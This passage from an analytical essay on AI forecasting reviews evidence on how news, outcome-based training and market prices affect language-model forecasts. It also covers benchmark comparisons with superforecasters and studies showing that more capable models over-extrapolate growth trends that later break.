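Across all 150 questions, news raised GPT-5's correct answers from 94 to 99 and lowered the other three models' by three to six, but these differences are small enough to be chance. Results changed more within subjects. With news, GPT-4.1 went from 10 to 17 correct answers out of 25 in finance, but from 16 to 11 in entertainment. The study's Brier scores are harder to trust. For geopolitics without news, GPT-4.1 was right 88 percent of the time but had a Brier score of 0.40. If every "yes" had come with a probability above 0.5 and every "no" with a probability below 0.5, the score could not have been worse than 0.34. Some models may have given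 their confidence in "no" where the scoring expected the probability of "yes".

Some systems have another model summarize the news, which can introduce errors. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) gives an example in which a summary included the false conclusion that a prediction market on the collapse of a ceasefire between Israel and Iran must already have resolved to "yes". The forecasting model gave a probability of 100 percent, while the market price was 0.6 percent.

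*Why know-it-all LLMs make second-rate forecasters*, a comment article on the finance site Risk.net, argues that models learn the status quo so thoroughly from old data that they need a lot of new data to recognize that it has changed. A model that simply matched frequencies and ignored dates would behave this way. If 10,000 articles described low inflation and 500 described the high inflation that followed, it would give high inflation a probability of less than 5 percent.

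But models can use dates, and a single article in the prompt can outweigh thousands in the training text, as the tariff example suggests. The Risk.net article includes no measurement of how much new data a model needs, and it is mainly about numerical series such as inflation. The forecaster it quotes most, Alexander Denev, co-founded a company that builds simpler competing models. The argument is most plausible when a search finds nothing about the change, perhaps because journalists have not noticed it yet, and the model has only its old training text to go on. When the search does find something, the greater danger may be that the model overreacts to it.

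### Training on outcomes

Developers can also reward the model based on actual outcomes instead of raters' judgments, by asking it questions that have since resolved and rewarding a low Brier score. If A has a 60 percent chance, the model then does best on average by saying 60 percent, however many articles predict A. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains a forecasting agent this way, shows that the same holds for any score that rewards honest probabilities.

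This is the most serious objection to the idea that training must favour the majority view, and experiments support it. *FutureWorld* (2026), which cites Turtel and colleagues (2025) among others for the reward, trained a model on live questions for eight days and found that its accuracy on 500 test questions generally improved. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several rewards on 965 questions kept out of training. Every trained version had a better Brier score and better calibration than the original model. The trained versions also gave low probabilities much more often, which probably moved them towards the status quo, since forecasting questions usually ask whether something will change.

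Rewarding a model only for correct answers does nothing to discourage overconfidence, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) points out. If A has a 60 percent chance, the model gets the same reward for calling A certain as for calling it slightly more likely than B. On open-ended questions, such as who will win an award, a Brier score alone can instead discourage guessing. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports the best results from adding the accuracy and Brier rewards together. With this combined reward, the model answered "Unknown" only about 4 percent of the time and made low-confidence guesses on hard questions.

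Training on outcomes is also noisy. The best forecast that a fair die will show a six is one in six, but after any single roll, a forecast of either 0 or 1 would have scored better. Levy tested the effect with maths problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. A model trained on the true answers got about 75 percent right. Levy trained another model on random "yes" or "no" outcomes, using each answer as the percentage chance of a "yes". This model got about 65 percent right, slightly worse than one rewarded only for correct formatting. On real forecasting questions, Levy's outcome-trained models ended up answering 50 percent to every question.

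Levy then used prices from the prediction market Polymarket as the target. After training, even a very small model came closer to those prices than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But this target rewards the model for agreeing with the crowd even when the crowd is wrong, a problem that training on outcomes could avoid. In a note added in October 2026, Levy wrote that a setting in the training method, since shown to harm calibration, had weakened the outcome-based results. The later successes suggest that noise makes outcome training harder but doesn't rule it out.

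A more lasting limit is that this training needs many questions whose answers become known. Developers can collect thousands of questions about next month's events, but not about how an industry will look in ten years. For such long-range questions, a model has to rely on its training text, its raters' preferences and whatever carries over from short-term forecasting.

If this mechanism operates, the pull towards the majority view should therefore be strongest when somebody asks a general-purpose model for a single account of the distant future, and weakest in numerical forecasts from a system trained on outcomes. The strength of either pull can't be predicted because nobody has measured the power γ for forecasts. A direct test would be to take questions with known outcomes, count the predictions for each outcome in articles about those questions, and compare a model's forecasts before and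 after post-training. If post-training sharpens the majority view, the forecasts should move towards the most commonly predicted outcome, even on questions where that prediction was wrong. Researchers would also have to measure whether different companies' models then make the same errors or offer the same ideas.

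## Do AI forecasters add anything to the crowd's view?

The best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best human forecasters. Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute with 500 questions in each round. Half are "dataset questions" about series such as share prices and conflict counts, and half are "market questions" from forecasting sites such as Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

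The top system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and has several language models make forecasts, which another model turns into a single probability. On market questions, it was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median. Across all questions, the gap between the two was small. If they were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as wide in the same direction 41 percent of the time.

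Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament that ranks people and machines together. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on August 20 a bot called laertes led the summer Cup with 661 points, 40 ahead of its nearest rival, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company but still compares these results to exhibition matches. Few people answer most of the questions in a Cup, while a bot can answer all of them. By November, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) counted the Cup among the contests in which AI equals or beats the best people.

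Metaculus also runs FutureEval, which compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals won by 20 points a question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) put their lead at 0.26 points in the latest season, down from 1.25 in the spring. Results varied so much between questions that two equally good teams would end up at least 0.26 points apart 94 percent of the time (p = 0.935). With this much noise, either team could still be modestly better. Four of the professionals beat every individual bot. Only the selected team of bots came this close to the professionals, as all 274 bots together finished 12.08 points behind them.

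### Accuracy without independence

A forecaster who repeats a good market price scores as well as the market without knowing anything about the question. Language models can do this on ForecastBench's main leaderboard, because their prompts include the price. In the benchmark's early results, copying the price would have beaten the language model with the best overall results. On 76 market questions that *AIA Forecaster* examined, that model had a Brier score of 0.109 even with the price in its prompt, while the price itself scored 0.096 (lower is better).

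*Not So Fast* (Good Judgment, July 2026) highlighted an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason to doubt AI forecasts, but the figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. The correlation suggests that the model read the price and adjusted it slightly. If its forecasts had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, a correlation of 0.994 would allow typical departures of only about four points.

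Correlation with the market price can't show whether a model adds anything to it, though. A model that worked out the right probability independently would also correlate strongly with an accurate price. And a few small departures from the price could be valuable if they came on questions where the market was wrong.

### How to measure added information

A better test is to combine the forecast with the price and see whether the mixture is more accurate than the price alone. The improvement is the forecast's added information. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, give a formula for it. Let *g* be the price, *f* the model's forecast and *y* the outcome (1 or 0). A mixture that gives the model a weight of λ is

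*h* = *g* + λ(*f* − *g*)

and its average Brier score is

E[(*g* − *y*)²] + 2λ*M* + λ²*A*

Here *A* is the average of (*f* − *g*)², which measures how far the model's forecasts are from the price. *M* is the average of (*f* − *g*)(*g* − *y*), which is negative if the forecasts tend to be below the price when the price is too high and above it when the price is too low. The best weight is −*M*/*A*, which improves the score by *M*²/*A*.

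Mixing a model's forecast with the market price helps only if the model's disagreements with the price tend to correct the market's errors. A model that copies the price adds nothing, and neither does one that departs from it at random, which has an *M* of zero even if its forecasts look bold.

Like the less accurate forecaster in the oil-price example, a model can do worse than the market and still be useful. Suppose a market prices every event in a group at 70 percent. Half the events have an 80 percent chance of happening and half have a 60 percent chance, but traders can't tell which are which. A model's forecasts are higher for the first half than for the second, but the gap between them is too large.

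| Forecast | Likelier half (%) | Less likely half (%) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 70 | 70 | 0.2100 |
| Model | 95 | 45 | 0.2225 |
| Mixture with 40 percent weight on the model | 80 | 60 | 0.2000 |

This model would rank below the market on a leaderboard, but the mixture gives the true probabilities exactly. In practice nobody knows the best weight in advance, so researchers have to estimate it from earlier questions and test it on later ones. They can't use the same questions for both, because a weight chosen after the outcomes are known can never make the score worse.

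### Scores measured against the price

ForecastBench's scores for market questions include a comparison with the market price, though the leaderboard doesn't show it. For each question, the scoring software subtracts the price's Brier score from the forecaster's. It averages these differences, adds the price's average Brier score over all market questions, and converts the sum *s* to an index of 100 × (1 − √*s*). Perfect forecasts score 100, and answering 50 percent to every question scores about 50.

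Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what a forecaster would score on this index by copying the price. Dominus is a pseudonym, but the analysis uses public data and comes with its code, so others can check it. These were the scores in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
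| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the price, the typical test model did little better than someone who answered 50 percent every time. Seeing the price improved its score by about 16 points, but it still would have done better by repeating the price unchanged.

Dominus also tested each of the 527 entries that had enough resolved questions, using 423,396 forecasts. Of these entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 13 entries would appear to beat the price by luck at the usual threshold, even if all 527 were exactly as good as the price. Two entries, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017), were significantly more accurate before the correction.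 Other people had singled out both before Dominus ran the tests, so they are stronger candidates for beating the price than two entries picked from the list afterward.

The figure of 442 is a little harsh. Dominus describes these entries as worse than the price they were given, but the test used the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days later. That later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 instead of 0.084, so an entry that copied the price in its prompt could have been counted as worse. Against the price in the prompt, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, about three quarters, scored no better than they would have by copying it, though this count does not account for luck.

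More importantly, the analysis tests whether a forecaster could replace the market, not whether it could improve the market's forecasts. The exaggerating model in the earlier example would fall below Dominus's line. A score above the line shows that a forecaster added something, but a score below it doesn't settle whether it did.

The analysis also doesn't show how many systems copy the market price. In one of the anonymous entries among the top 30, 67 percent of forecasts came within half a percentage point of a market price. But half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0 or 100 percent, where independent forecasters would often land close together. Dominus accepts that a forecast's closeness to the market price doesn't show how the system reached it. The superforecasters also saw the price, and some of them used it, including one who wrote that the market's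 36 percent seemed about right.

The many near-certain questions also limit how much any forecaster can improve on the crowd. If an event has a 3 percent chance and the market price matches it, even a forecaster who knew the outcome in advance could improve the expected Brier score by only 0.029, compared with 0.25 for an event with a 50 percent chance.

### The dispute over the human baseline

Good Judgment mainly objects that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with old human forecasts. The superforecasters answered its questions once, in July 2024. They worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas Good Judgment's own forecasters discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. In experiments during the IARPA tournament, teams did better than individuals.

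The institute concedes much of this in its July report. It warns that the comparison with the 2024 forecasts grows less reliable over time, results may shift as more questions resolve, and the overlapping confidence intervals are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, along with questions about the full range of values a quantity could take.

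Until a new round replaces the old one, the comparison between superforecasters and AI systems depends on the market price. The human score comes from 57 resolved questions in one round, while the AI entries answered up to 3,076 questions in other rounds, so the two groups have no questions in common. The method compares each group with the price on its own questions and assumes that the price was equally hard to beat in both cases. Dominus found that the mix of certain and uncertain questions made almost no difference to the superforecasters' score. But if markets have become more efficient since 2024, the AI systems had a harder price to beat. If superforecasters have improved, for instance by using AI themselves, the old baseline is too low and makes the AI systems look better by comparison.

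The published index has added to the confusion. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported scores on market questions of 80.3 for the superforecasters and 75.8 for the best AI system. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. The pool of questions had become harder for the market, which increased the adjustment that the formula applies equally to everyone. This lowered all the scores and narrowed the gaps between them, but it could not change anyone's rank. Cassi's system passed the superforecasters because its forecasts were better relative to the market price.

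Good Judgment also objects that a sports database or a climate record could settle some of the questions. It offers as better evidence a *Financial Times* test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on decisions by the US Federal Reserve. By Good Judgment's account, the AI only matched the market, and its written reasons show why. For the April 2026 meeting, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment's forecasters were certain of a rate cut in September 2025, when the market's probability was in the low 90s and the AI's had dropped below 90 percent.

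The AI's written reasons are useful evidence of crowd-following. The rate cut is much weaker evidence. With the market at 92 percent, a correct forecast of 100 percent improves on the market's Brier score by 0.0064. If the cut had not come, that forecast would have scored 0.1536 worse than the market's, enough to erase the gains from 24 such successes. Good Judgment also quotes Metaculus's finding that professionals beat bots "by a large margin", but results from the 2026 seasons have superseded that finding.

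### Direct tests on busy markets

Vaticinus Research, which builds forecasting systems, directly tested whether AI forecasts add information to the market price in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026). Using ForecastBench's data, it fitted one statistical model that predicted outcomes from the market price alone and another that used both the price and an AI forecast. The gain in fit, measured in nats (natural-log units), shows how much more probability the second model gave to what actually happened. A gain of 0.1 nats would raise a typical probability of 60 percent to about 66 percent.

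Adding any second forecast to the crowd's, even a random one, improves the fit to the data at hand. With *N* questions, the expected gain from a worthless forecast is 1/(2*N*), or 0.01 nats for 50 questions. Vaticinus subtracted this amount. The remaining gain averaged about 0.001 nats over 25 rounds between July 2024 and May 2026 and more than 300 set-ups of models from many companies. This is equivalent to raising a probability from 60 percent to 60.07 percent. Newer models did no better than older ones.

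In the one round with human data, superforecasters improved on the market price by about 0.09 nats. Their questions may have been easier, so Vaticinus also compared them with the models on the same 56 questions. The superforecasters improved on the price by 0.084 nats, while the models made it very slightly worse. The difference was 0.087 nats (95 percent interval 0.004 to 0.177), so the human advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Some of it may also come from correcting a known bias in market prices, which a simple formula could do.

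Most of the models in this test were standard ones that ForecastBench's staff ran with simple prompts. Systems that outside teams built, with their own research tools, added more on average (0.004 nats), but that gain fell to almost nothing when their best round was excluded. The data also end just as the systems that reached parity in July were entering the benchmark.

Standard models may have little to add because they know little about the questions. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models only the wording of 3,000 Polymarket questions. On questions that resolved from mid-2025 on, a forecast that always gave the overall frequency of "yes" had a Brier score of 0.216 (lower is better). Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, and the newer versions were no better than the older ones. The study did not compare the models with market prices, but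 a model without recent news will rarely correct a price that traders update all day.

News search changes this, according to *AIA Forecaster*. The hedge fund Bridgewater built the system, whose agents choose their own searches and follow up on what they find. On the market questions from ForecastBench, Bridgewater's researchers ran it with and without search and with and without the price:

| Forecast | Brier score |
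|---|---|
| Language model without search or price | 0.116 |
| Language model with the price, no search | 0.103 |
| Market price alone | 0.096 |
| Language model with search, no price | 0.085 |
| Language model with search and price | 0.075 |

With search, the system forecast more accurately than the market price. The researchers didn't show it the price, and they blocked the main prediction-market sites to keep it from looking the price up. This is the clearest sign in the report that an AI system added information the crowd did not have. But the result rests on 76 questions about events that were already over, and searching for past events can turn up the outcome. The researchers estimate that about 1.65 percent of search results revealed something from after the forecast date.

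In their larger test, of 1,610 forecasts on 322 heavily traded markets, the best mixture gave the system about a third of the weight, as mentioned earlier. The market price had a Brier score of 0.1106 and the system 0.1258. Under Tiwari and colleagues' formula, these figures imply a score of about 0.106 for the mixture, roughly 5 percent better than the price alone. They also imply that the system and the market typically disagreed by about 21 percentage points, which rules out close copying. A small set of live forecasts, where leaks were impossible, also came close to the market's accuracy.

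The markets' advantage is partly speed. In June 2025, when Elon Musk announced that the AI model Grok 4 would be released just after July 4, the price of a contract on its release that year jumped to between 95 and 99 percent. Prophet Arena, the benchmark behind *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, tested models on 1,367 events from prediction markets, giving every model the same news and prices. The models were slower than the markets to incorporate information as an event drew near. Prophet Arena also measures the profit from betting on a model's forecasts. This measure rewards disagreement with the price only when the disagreement proves right. Its developers call the returns promising. A model's bets can be profitable even if its Brier score is worse than the market's, as in the example of the exaggerating model.

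### Thinner markets and smaller crowds

Tiwari and colleagues make the strongest case that weak models can add information. They collected 4,974 resolved questions that a market, crowd or statistical model had already forecast. They then asked four openly available models to forecast the same questions without search and without seeing the existing forecasts. The best model's Brier score was about 25 percent worse than that of the existing forecasts. Even so, a weighted mixture of all the sources was 3.35 percent better than the existing forecasts (95 percent interval, 1.8 to 4.9), with weights estimated only from questions that had already resolved. The gain remained after a correction for errors that simply recalibrating the existing forecasts could have removed.

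Almost none of the gain came from Polymarket, the busiest of the sources.

| Source of the existing forecast | Questions | Brier score | Brier score with the models added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 |
| Manifold | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 |
| INFER, a forecasting crowd | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 |
| Other crowds in ForecastBench | 912 | 0.0582 | 0.0552 |
| Statistical models | 520 | 0.1737 | 0.1691 |

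The same pattern appeared within the sources. The models had a combined weight of 20 percent in the mixture on the quarter of questions with the fewest traders or forecasters, and 3 percent on the quarter with the most. A large crowd has probably already used whatever a language model learned from its training text, while a crowd of ten may have missed it. This is a correlation, though, and questions that attract few people may differ in other ways from those that attract many.

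Tiwari and colleagues' result is hard to fully reconcile with Vaticinus's near-zero figure. A very rough conversion puts their gain between 0.01 and 0.02 nats, many times what Vaticinus found but still well below the superforecasters' 0.09. Part of the difference may be that they used four models at once and weighted each source separately. Their forecasts were also retrospective. They required each model's training data to end at least 31 days before the forecast date, but they cannot rule out that the models had seen some outcomes. On 1,173 later questions held out as a check, the gain was similar in size but no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

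They also found that showing a model the existing forecast roughly halved what it could add, from 0.00153 to 0.00072 on the Brier scale. This is compatible with the Bridgewater experiment, in which seeing the price made the system more accurate, because the two results measure different things. A model that sees the price has better information, so its own forecast improves. But that forecast also reflects less of the model's independent view, so combining it with the price afterward helps less. (Vaticinus found no such loss, but its models added almost nothing to begin with.) A planner who wants one number is therefore better off letting the model see the market price, while one who already has the price and wants a second opinion is better off asking the model without mentioning it.

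AI systems could add more by finding evidence that traders have not read. De Neufville describes a system that interpreted Amharic-language election results from the files of Ethiopia's election board and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Few human forecasters would do that much work for one forecast, but these examples don't show that the system beat the crowd on either question.

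Many questions that matter to an organization have no market, so a model has no price to copy and researchers have no easy way to measure what it adds. Alexander puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining tests for AI. One example is estimating how the chance of a stock market crash would change if the Democrats won the next election. These forecasts are harder to score than ordinary ones because, if the Democrats lose, nobody learns what would have happened had they won.

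## Extreme outcomes and broken trends

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from yes/no questions, which can hide large errors about extreme outcomes. Suppose two forecasters predict a state's measles cases for a given week. Both see a 70 percent chance of more than 150 cases, but the first sees a 10 percent chance of more than 1,000, while the second sees a 10 percent chance of more than 5,000. If the state reports 200 cases, both get a Brier score of 0.09 on the question "Will there be more than 150?", even though a hospital preparing for the 10 percent case would need five times as many beds under the second forecast.

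### Scoring the whole range

Researchers ask for quantile forecasts to detect such differences. Each quantile forecast is a number that the outcome should fall at or below with a stated probability. For example, a 90th-percentile forecast of 1,000 cases means a 90 percent chance of 1,000 cases or fewer. Benchmarks often use the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles.

Pinball loss scores each of these numbers. For a forecast *q* at level τ (0.9 for the 90th percentile) and an outcome *y*, the loss is

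τ(*y* − *q*) if *y* is above *q*, and (1 − τ)(*q* − *y*) if it is below

With 200 cases, the 90th-percentile forecast of 1,000 receives a penalty of 0.1 × 800 = 80, and the forecast of 5,000 receives 0.1 × 4,800 = 480. If there had been 6,000 cases, the penalties would have been 4,500 and 900, so the bold forecast would have scored much better. Raising the forecast by one case adds 0.1 to the penalty if the outcome is lower and subtracts 0.9 if it is higher. Forecasters therefore minimize their expected penalty by honestly reporting the number they think the outcome has only a 10 percent chance of exceeding.

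The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole forecast. If *F*(*z*) is the probability that the forecaster gives to an outcome of *z* or less, the score is

∫ (*F*(*z*) − **1**[*z* ≥ *y*])² d*z*

where **1**[*z* ≥ *y*] is 1 if *z* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. At each *z*, the squared term is the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be *z* or less?", so CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. It also equals twice the average pinball loss over all percentiles. Lower is better.

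A forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance of more than 3,000 cases gets a Brier score of just 0.01 if there turn out to be 200. But CRPS adds up the squared error across all thresholds, so giving the same 10 percent chance of exceeding each threshold from 1,000 to 5,000 adds 40 to the score (0.01 × 4,000).

### When fast growth breaks off

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) used CRPS to test 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and found that more capable models made worse long-range forecasts of things that grew fast and then stopped. The paper measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and calculated its rank correlation with accuracy. The correlation is +1 if more capable models are always more accurate and −1 if they are always less accurate.

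Their first test used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes the method. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60, which includes the history of measures such as each civilization's treasury and territory. It then gives five quantiles for the value of a quantity at 30-turn intervals up to turn 270, and the software continues the game to produce the actual values. No training text can contain the answers, and collapses are common enough to study. The models understood the reports, since they made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60 itself. The task seems to be hard for people too. In a pilot, the average forecast of ten participants did no better than spreading the probability evenly over the five ranges they were given.

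At turn 90, more capable models were more accurate, with a correlation of +0.67. By turn 270 the correlation had fallen to −0.42, meaning that more capable models were less accurate. The correlation was negative for the four quantities that often shrink (treasury, territory, population and number of cities) and positive for the two that rarely do (technologies and overall score). According to the main text, the probability of this split arising by chance is 1 in 64, but according to an appendix it is higher because the six quantities come from the same games. The treasury, which fell by more than 40 percent from its peak in 91 percent of the worlds, also accounts for much of the effect. For the other three shrinking quantities, the correlation was −0.26, which could be due to chance.

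The games could not show whether growth or collapse caused the problem, so Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics. In the model, the number of new infections each day is β × *S* × *I* / *N*, where *S* is the number of people who can still catch the disease, *I* the number infected, *N* the population and β the rate of transmission. While almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow exponentially. Between day 70 and day 149, a public-health measure cuts β by 30 to 70 percent. The language models saw only the first 60 days, as a list of numbers with no explanation. For comparison, the language models also forecast series that grew in a straight line and then dropped suddenly.

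| Series | Longest forecast | Correlation between capability and accuracy | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game worlds | 210 turns | −0.42 | −0.72 to −0.02 |
| Simulated epidemics | 210 days | −0.62 | −0.83 to −0.26 |
| Straight-line growth with a drop | 210 steps | +0.61 | +0.30 to +0.82 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 | −0.69 to −0.03 |
| COVID-19 in 60 countries | 210 days | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
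| House prices in 19 US cities from 2006 | 36 months | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
| Hyperinflation, 12 episodes | 48 months | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |

On the straight-line series, more capable models did better even when the drop was permanent, so a crash alone doesn't produce the reversal. The tests didn't include a series that keeps accelerating, where bold extrapolation might have been more accurate.

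Merrill and colleagues picked the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because they knew the growth had ended, so these series can show that the failure occurs in real data but not how often. The measles data are a fairer sample because they include all 1,339 combinations of state and season with adequate records, covering both mild and severe seasons. Models saw 12 weeks of rising cases. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (+0.64), about the same at eight weeks and worse from 12 weeks on. But the trend was certain to break in these data too, because every measles season peaks and then declines.

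Influenza showed no reversal. The correlation was +0.14 for recent American data and +0.22 for severe epidemics between 1919 and 1951, and neither differed clearly from zero. Merrill and colleagues had predicted this, because flu grows less explosively than measles. But the historical result rests on only seven models, and the recent one is too imprecise to rule out a mild reversal.

### What the models did wrong

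The reversal comes from the upper tail. In the games, the correlation between capability and accuracy for the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 at turn 90 to −0.57 at turn 270, while for the 10th percentile it hardly changed. More capable models raised their high-end forecasts to follow the growth, but they didn't lower their low-end forecasts to allow for a collapse. At the longest ranges, the low-end treasury forecasts were too high, with about half of the outcomes falling below the stated 10th percentile, according to Lee and colleagues.

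Yes/no scoring would not have shown this. When Merrill and colleagues turned the game forecasts for the four shrinking quantities into probabilities of exceeding a typical outcome, the more capable models scored better, with a correlation of +0.50. On CRPS, the same forecasts gave −0.51. For measles, they tried nine thresholds, from a low case count to one that only a tenth of the outcomes exceeded, and more capable models had better Brier scores at all nine. Since CRPS is the sum of the Brier scores at every threshold, the more capable models' worse CRPS must come mainly from thresholds outside this range, probably case counts far higher than almost any state reported.

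The size of the errors shows the same pattern. At 16 weeks, three models from the French company Mistral, all in the lower half of the capability ranking, had an average CRPS of about 390 to 420 cases. o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and one version of Grok 4.1 each averaged more than 100,000. Leaving out the Mistral models weakens the measles correlation at 16 weeks to −0.20, which could be due to chance, so the result depends heavily on a few models at each extreme.

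Most of the measles forecasts were too low. At 16 weeks, only 21 percent of outcomes fell below the stated 90th percentile, when 90 percent should have. In the games, 61 percent did. More capable models came closer to 90 percent in both cases, so they were better calibrated by this measure. Merrill and colleagues explain these models' poor CRPS by saying that a high upper tail helps the score in the rare severe season but hurts it more in the many ordinary ones. That doesn't fit the measles figures well, because most measles outcomes were above the stated 90th percentile. A more likely explanation is that the capable models usually underestimated by less but occasionally overestimated by a huge amount.

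Whether a high upper tail is a mistake depends on how likely the extreme outcome is. In the measles example, the bold forecast's penalty is 400 higher than the cautious one's if there are 200 cases and 3,600 lower if there are 6,000. If those are the only two possible outcomes, the bold forecast is better whenever the chance of 6,000 cases is above 10 percent. This doesn't justify the worst forecasts in the study, but a moderately high upper tail could be what a hospital needs.

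Merrill and colleagues' result is evidence that models continue trends, not that they follow the crowd. The models had no market price or expert opinion to copy, and in most tests they didn't know what the numbers measured. The result therefore supports only part of the argument's third premise. Models can fail badly when a trend breaks, but they can do so without holding the mainstream view. An epidemiologist who expected the outbreak to peak, for example, would have disagreed with the model's forecast.

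The finding also seems to conflict with Bini and colleagues' earlier finding that larger models extrapolated less than smaller ones. But their series fluctuated around a constant average, and they compared forecasts one step ahead. At such short ranges, more capable models did better in Merrill and colleagues' tests too.

Older statistical methods have the opposite weakness. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), a study of why forecasters missed the inflation of 2021, attributes their low forecasts to the same imbalance as in the earlier example of news articles, with calm years far outnumbering supply shocks in the data. Standard tests for a break can't help, because they look for changes in past data and a new shock hasn't produced any data yet. One remedy is to give more weight to past episodes that resemble the present, but this works only if somebody recognizes the resemblance in time. Language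 models might be expected to do this well because they are trained on a wide range of text.

### Does knowing the subject help?

Merrill and colleagues tested this by telling the models what the numbers represented. For COVID-19, naming the country and the start date changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, so more capable models were again more accurate. For house prices, naming the city removed the reversal. The reversal shrank for measles and the simulated epidemics but not for hyperinflation. For measles, one sentence saying that the series described a communicable disease changed the 20-week correlation from −0.50 to −0.08. A general warning that "the current trend may or may not continue" helped with house prices but not with COVID-19 or hyperinflation.

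The COVID-19 improvement may be partly memory, since a model that knows the country and the date could recall how the epidemic went. But recognizing an episode isn't always enough to forecast it well, as the hyperinflation results show. When Merrill and colleagues asked four models what was happening in each country's economy at the time, they identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. While forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Opus 4.6 noted that hyperinflation "could also stabilize (currency reform)", but it still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

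### Size and post-training

More capable models differ from weaker ones in many ways, so Merrill and colleagues also compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. They used two sizes, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), each with and without post-training. The models continued 100 simulated epidemics as plain lists of numbers. The table shows the average CRPS 210 days ahead, excluding the most extreme series at both ends, followed by the median.

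| Model | Trimmed average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, no post-training | 3,100 | 190 |
| 70 billion, post-trained | 1,100,000 | 230 |
| 405 billion, no post-training | 67,000 | 680 |
| 405 billion, post-trained | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 23,000 |

Larger size and post-training each increased the errors, and the combination increased them further. Post-training multiplied the error at least tenfold in 41 percent of the series for the smaller model and in 63 percent for the larger one. On straight-line series without a crash, all four models scored between 5.8 and 7.3. They also forecast epidemics about equally well 16 days ahead.

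None of the simulated populations had more than a million people, so a forecast that was off by 10¹⁶ infections was impossible, and anyone who knew what the numbers meant would reject it. People also don't normally use a post-trained model to continue a bare list of numbers. The comparison covers everything Meta did after the first stage of training, so it can't isolate the effect of preference training. Still, it is rare direct evidence that post-training can concentrate a model's output on one continuation, as the sharpening formula predicts, although here that continuation was a trend rather than a majority opinion.

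### Newer models

Claude Opus 4.6 was the most capable model in these tests, and several generations have followed it. The most similar test of newer models is *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which also used Freeciv and asked for five quantiles. A model scores 0 if it does no better than a simple trend forecast and about 0.68 if it knows everything about the game except future random events. All eleven models beat the trend forecast. GLM-5.3 led with 0.37, followed by Kimi K3 with 0.34 and Claude Opus 5 with 0.33, while the weakest model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.03. The rank correlation between these scores and a general index of capability, calculated from the published figures, is about +0.84.

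This is encouraging, but CivWorldBench's scoring is much more lenient towards wild overestimates. It converts the treasury and population figures to logarithms, so the penalty for the bold forecast in the measles example would be only twice that for the cautious one, instead of six times. The benchmark also limits the penalty for a very bad forecast, because any loss more than twice that of the trend forecast gets the same score. The newer models may have stopped making enormous errors, or the scoring may no longer show them. Rescoring their forecasts with Merrill and colleagues' method would show which explanation is right.

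CivWorldBench also tests how models react to a sudden change. The software copies a saved game, changes one thing, such as the amount of gold in a treasury, and continues both versions. The models read about the change and revise their forecasts. Nearly all of them would have forecast better by assuming that the change had no effect. They also revised their forecasts about as much after trivial changes as after important ones. This is over-reaction, like the exaggerated response to news that Karkar and Chopra described, and the opposite of status quo bias.

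### Unlikely events

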